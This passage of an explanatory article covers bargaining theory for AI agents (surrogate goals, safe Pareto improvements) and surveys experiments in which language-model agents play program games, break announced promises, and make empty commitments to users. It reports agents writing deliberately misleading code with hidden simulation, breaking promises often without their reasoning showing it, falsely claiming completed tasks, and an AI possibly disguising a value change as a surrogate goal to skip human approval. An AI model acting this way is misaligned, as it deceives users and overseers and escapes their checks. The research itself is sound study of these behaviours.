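In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but both propose that if the demands clash, each side will attempt a takeover without using a doomsday device. The agents still fight, but less destructively. They could also agree to accept the result of a simulated war, for which single combat between champions is a historical precedent.

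The fallback can't be too generous. Suppose that whenever both drivers in Chicken choose to go straight, their programs make them both swerve instead. Going straight then yields 4 if the other driver swerves and 3 if not, while swerving yields 3 or 1, so both drivers choose to go straight. A driver who expected the other to swerve now gets 3 instead of 4, and so has a reason to reject the arrangement.

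DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore use a fallback that leaves each player no worse off than if it had fully conceded. In Chicken, this means replacing the crash with a lottery worth 1 to each driver, the same as the payoff from swerving while the other goes straight. A driver facing an opponent bound to go straight then gains nothing by refusing to swerve. Choosing among several safe Pareto improvements is another bargaining problem when players prefer different ones. To help with this, the programs can offer a set of acceptable fallbacks within this limit.

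Even this fallback can encourage tougher demands. If each driver goes straight half the time, they clash one time in four, and the fallback raises their average payoff from 2 to 2¼. But when the other driver goes straight, clashing is now no worse than swerving. If both respond by always going straight, each gets 1, less than the 2 they averaged without the fallback.

The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions meant to prevent this. *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the other side hadn't joined the arrangement. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to make the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. Suppose an agent demands 60% whether or not the other side joins, but would have demanded 50% if it had known the other side would stay out. It satisfies participation independence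 but violates foreknowledge independence. Researchers disagree about whether foreknowledge independence, the stricter condition, is necessary.

DiGiovanni and colleagues' results also depend on other assumptions, which the Center on Long-Term Risk examines:

- Players choose their programs independently. The argument may still work if one commits first, but the group hasn't confirmed this.
- A player doesn't expect those who reject renegotiation to bargain harder against those who accept it. The reasoning is that the offer of a fallback can exclude anyone who bargains harder. But an opponent might look only at whether the player accepts renegotiation at all, and demand more if it does.
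- Each player can check how the other's program would have responded to different programs. Without this, a player might fear that its offer will be exploited. A surrogate goal may be easier to verify, since the other side would only have to confirm the change of goals.

The group also points out that one of the paper's algorithms offers a fallback even to opponents that bargain more aggressively. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this flaw.

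Oesterheld himself raised a further objection to the original theory. A safe Pareto improvement is better for everyone than the default way of playing, but a player might have a third option that it prefers to both. Aliceland, for example, does better under the agreement than if it leaves the armed game to its representative. It might do better still by publicly binding itself to demand the desert with an army before Bobbesia has committed to anything.

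This makes timing important. If an agent adopts a surrogate goal before it decides what to demand, it sets its demands while it still has something to lose from threats against that goal. If it fixes its demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later absorb the threats, it has less reason to moderate them. So an agent that rushes into other commitments may lose the chance to use a surrogate goal well.

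Developers could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers a rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed the people who could approve the change, an AI bound by this rule could never adopt a surrogate goal. The group suggests allowing surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone. But an AI could misuse this exception by describing some other change as a surrogate goal, so developers would need a precise test for what counts as one.

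## What language-model agents do with these means

Language models can read and write code, so agents built on them can put some of this theory into practice. In the experiments described here, from 2025 and 2026, no model changed its own weights or goals. Some models wrote programs to play for them, which comes closest to the self-modification described in the earlier sections. Others only read that the other side had bound itself, or announced what they would do without being bound to do it.

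### Programs that read each other's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could predict what such programs do. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked the models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, answered correctly for 87.6% of the programs. When told to reason step by step, DeepSeek-V3 scored 86.3% and GPT-4.1 scored 85.1%. When the researchers replaced almost every name in the code with a meaningless string, the three models still scored 84.2%, 81.7% and 83.8%, so their accuracy depended little on names. Programs that use random numbers were harder to predict.

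An error rate of about one in eight needn't prevent cooperation, since a responder in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example can tolerate any chance of betrayal below 2/3. But the responder also needs to know whether a program would punish a defector, and the test doesn't measure that. It counts both tit for tat and a program that always cooperates as cooperative, although only tit for tat would punish defection.

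Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs against each other. Every agent ran on Kimi-K2, an open-weight model from July 2025. Each of the ten runs had ten stages, and each stage went as follows:

1. The agent reads its opponent's previous program and the results so far.
2. It describes a strategy in words and turns this into a Python program.
3. The two programs play each other, and each can read the other's current code while it plays.

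One game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the running example, except that a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid and pick up coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

Some agents were told only to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively and without deception, and a third group could mislead the opponent wherever this helped. A second model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. The deceptive agents most often tried to exploit a weakness, and only they wrote misleading programs with any regularity. The agents told only to maximise their score mixed attack and defence.

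The agents gained little from deception and did not score much more than their opponents in either game. Agents of every type scored highest against cooperative agents, which lost a moderate amount to the other two types.

One deceptive agent in the Coin Game did not carry out the deception it had planned. It noticed that its opponent always headed for a coin by a fixed rule, and planned to simulate the opponent's next step before choosing its own. It also planned to hide the simulation behind a decoy function and a comment describing the code as a slightly improved simple rule. The finished program contains neither the decoy nor the comment, and the loop that simulates the opponent is clearly visible. The instructions for writing the code had forbidden comments, which may partly explain the omissions.

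The programs made little use of their ability to read the opponent's code, and they inspected it much less after the first stage. The agents still reacted to each other, since GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. They did this by studying the old code between stages and writing a new program, rather than by having the program analyse its opponent during play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became shorter and simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat. Because tit for tat needs earlier moves to react to, the experiment provides little evidence about whether models would cooperate in the one-shot program game.

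Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate evolution among the three types of agent. In the Coin Game, the plain maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of either all cooperative or all deceptive agents was stable.

A separate experiment comes closer to program equilibrium. DeepSeek-V3-0324 (March 2025) wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, not just exact copies as CliqueBot does. The two programs in each pair came from independent runs of the model, so they could not agree on a format. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, they cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they did so again in 305 of 306 cases, so almost all the defections came before both programs had first cooperated in the same round. The prompt had suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for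 tat, so the similarity check may explain only part of this result.

### Rewriting a program in reply to another

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini improve two players' programs in turn. The model reads one player's program, which stays fixed, and writes a program for the other player, then revises it using error messages and records of trial games. The players then swap roles.

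This worked well in three games in which both players always get the same payoff. In the hardest, each gets 11 if both choose their first action, but each loses 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. A player who can't tell what the other will do has good reason to avoid the first action. When o4-mini could read the other player's code, it reached the best outcome almost at once. It did less well in a foraging game on a grid, where two agents have to pick up each piece of food together. The average score fluctuated and fell towards the end, and Lin and colleagues took the best pair of programs from the 16th revision.

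Neither player in these games can gain at the other's expense, so neither has any use for promises or threats. The method would also need to change before it could produce a conditional promise, because the model reads the opponent's code but the program it writes does not.

### Being told that the other side is bound

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to other players' commitments. The benchmark has 1,535 short stories about risks from AI, each built on one of six two-player games. In one story, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and accelerating their development while a rival faces the same choice. A model answers separately for each player, without seeing the other answer, and the benchmark records whether the two choices give the highest total payoff.

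Six models reached that outcome in 62% of the stories on average. Cobben and colleagues then added a paragraph to each story in one of five versions:

- **Message:** the other side says it will take the action that leads to the jointly best outcome.
- **Contract:** the other side has signed a binding agreement to take that action.
- **Mediator:** a respected third party recommends that the model take its own part in that outcome.
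- **Penalties:** both sides have signed a contract that fines either of them for departing from it.
- **Payment:** the other side offers to pay the model for cooperating.

The mediator raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points and the contract by only 3, with the others in between. In Chicken, the message and the contract made crashes more common. Both players crashed in 6% of the stories when nothing was added, in 26% with the message and in 38% with the contract.

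The theory predicts the contract's weak effect, because an unconditional commitment to cooperate gives a responder in the Prisoner's Dilemma no reason to cooperate too. In Chicken, each player was told that the other was bound to swerve but not that it was bound itself, and often both went straight and crashed. Real contracts would have made that impossible. The experiment therefore measures how models exploit or reward another player's commitment, not how well two committed players do.

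The mediator's success is harder to explain by incentives, since a recommendation changes nobody's payoffs. The models may simply have followed its advice, whereas the message and the contract mention only the other side's action. Gains also varied widely between models. Averaged over all the additions, DeepSeek V3.2 gained 31 points and GPT-5 Mini only 4, though GPT-5 Mini had started much higher.

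### Telling one game from another

Cobben and colleagues also asked models to name the game behind a story and to find its equilibria. The table shows these scores alongside how often two copies of a model both cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, first in the stories and then with only the payoffs and neutral labels for the actions. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores don't describe current models.

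| Model | Names the game | Finds the equilibria | Both cooperate, story | Both cooperate, payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.3% | 88.2% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 96.5% | 83.8% | 44% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.7% | 87.3% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.7% | 87.2% | 75% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 90.5% | 80.6% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 53.4% | 79% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.4% | 46.9% | 84% | 8% |

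The newer models could usually tell which game they faced, but this didn't make them more cooperative. The two models that were worst at naming the game cooperated most. How the researchers presented the game affected cooperation far more. Claude Opus 4.5, which has no score for naming games in the benchmark, cooperated with its copy in 98% of the stories and in none of the games that showed only payoffs. So an agent that works out its commitments from a payoff table might meet a partner that behaves quite differently when it sees the same game as a story.

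A model can cooperate in a story without making a conditional commitment. In Cobben and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma stories, Claude Opus 4.5 could not see what its partner would do, so it cooperated with defectors too. When the researchers matched its answers with those of the other models, the share of stories that ended in mutual cooperation fell by about 44 percentage points.

A model that recognises a game must still work out which commitment the game rewards. It might recognise Chicken, for example, but not realise that the game rewards binding oneself to go straight. In the benchmark, the researchers chose the commitments, and always ones that pointed to the jointly best outcome. A model came closest to choosing freely in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, where Kimi-K2 settled on reciprocal programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which rewards conditional cooperation. But tit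 for tat is so well known that the model may have remembered it instead of deriving it. In the Coin Game, which has no such famous solution, the cooperative agents died out in the simulated evolution.

### Whether announcements predict actions

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models keep a promise when nothing binds them to it. Nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, played one-shot games for three to five players. The researchers assigned each player's public announcement, and the model then chose its real action in private. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases, with rates between 54% and 68% for most models.

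Some departures from the announcements helped the group. The researchers worked through every combination of announcements, including some that no sensible player would make. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone suffers a large loss unless somebody bears a cost. If all the players have announced that they won't volunteer, a model that volunteers anyway breaks its word but helps everyone, including itself. In other games, such as one where players pay into a shared pool, every profitable departure hurt the group. The models also hadn't chosen their promises, which may have made the promises easier to break.

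For most of the models, the written reasoning usually showed no sign that the model was aware it was breaking a promise. This makes it harder to catch broken promises by reading a model's reasoning for signs of deceit.

A second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and chose its action after seeing everyone's announcements. Afterwards it rated how much it trusted each of the others.

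How often an agent broke its word depended heavily on the game:

- GPT-5.2, from December 2025, did so 96.7% of the time in the Diner's Dilemma, where a group splits the bill equally and each diner chooses a cheap or an expensive meal. In Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort, the figure was 15.3%.
- Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, never broke its word in Weakest Link, but did so 61.9% of the time in the Volunteer's Dilemma.
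- Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, ranged from 10.2% in a fishing game to 98.6% in a game about a bar that is enjoyable only when fewer than half the players go.

When there are only two actions, an agent whose announcements are almost always false is still predictable, provided the others know this and know which model the agent is. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and each averaged 2.99, just under the 3 that each gets when everyone orders cheap meals. The GPT-5.2 agents broke their word about as often but ordered expensive meals, and each got 2.

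Some agents changed with experience. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Claude agents all broke their word in the first round, but only 6% did in the second and between 12% and 28% did later. When players paid into a shared pool, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 went from almost always breaking their word to rarely doing so. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke its word more often over time, rising from 10% to more than 33%. An agent can also keep its word by announcing the selfish action and then taking it, so a falling rate doesn't prove that agents have become more cooperative.

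In groups that mixed models, some agents treated announcements as binding and others treated them as empty talk. This created gaps in payoffs from the first round, and the gaps remained after ten rounds. An agent's trust in announcements may therefore be justified among copies of itself but reduce its payoff in mixed groups.

Agents' private plans can reveal more than their announcements. In the games with the most broken promises, when an agent broke its word, its plan already contained the action it later took in more than 90% of cases. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's plans revealed only 4.5% of its broken promises in advance. Shi and colleagues add that a plan is also text the model has generated, and may not reflect the process that leads to the action.

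### Promises without the means to keep them

An agent may also promise something it has no way to do. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises of this kind to users, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it. They gave models 293 requests for reminders, alerts, callbacks and similar services, and varied which tools the models had.

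With no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open-weight models (Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B) promised something impossible in 37.2% of their replies and falsely claimed to have already done something in another 8.7%, a total failure rate of 45.9%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed less often (4.4%), mostly because it told users that it couldn't do what they asked. The 4.4% figure is less certain because GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies, including its own.

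The judging was somewhat too strict, but the small models still failed in at least 31.5% of cases even if every reply that human annotators would have judged more leniently counts as a success. The failure rate also depends on the requests. The researchers wrote about half of them from templates. The rest came from collections of voice commands and customer-support requests, and the small models failed in only about a quarter of their replies to those.

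A tool for scheduling reminders made it possible for the agents to keep a promise, but only if they used it before their turn ended. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for missing details, the small models skipped this step for 7.6% of the promises that needed it, and GPT-6.1 Sol skipped it for 1.2%.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the small models. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

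| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Refusals of possible requests, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State when the agent runs and what it can do | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct it to use the tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite failures | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The remedies mostly turned empty promises into honest refusals. None of them made the models reliably use the scheduler when they promised a reminder. Using the scheduler binds the agent, because the reminder will then go out whatever the model would say later. A user or another agent can therefore tell whether such a promise will hold by checking for the scheduled task rather than relying on the model's statement.
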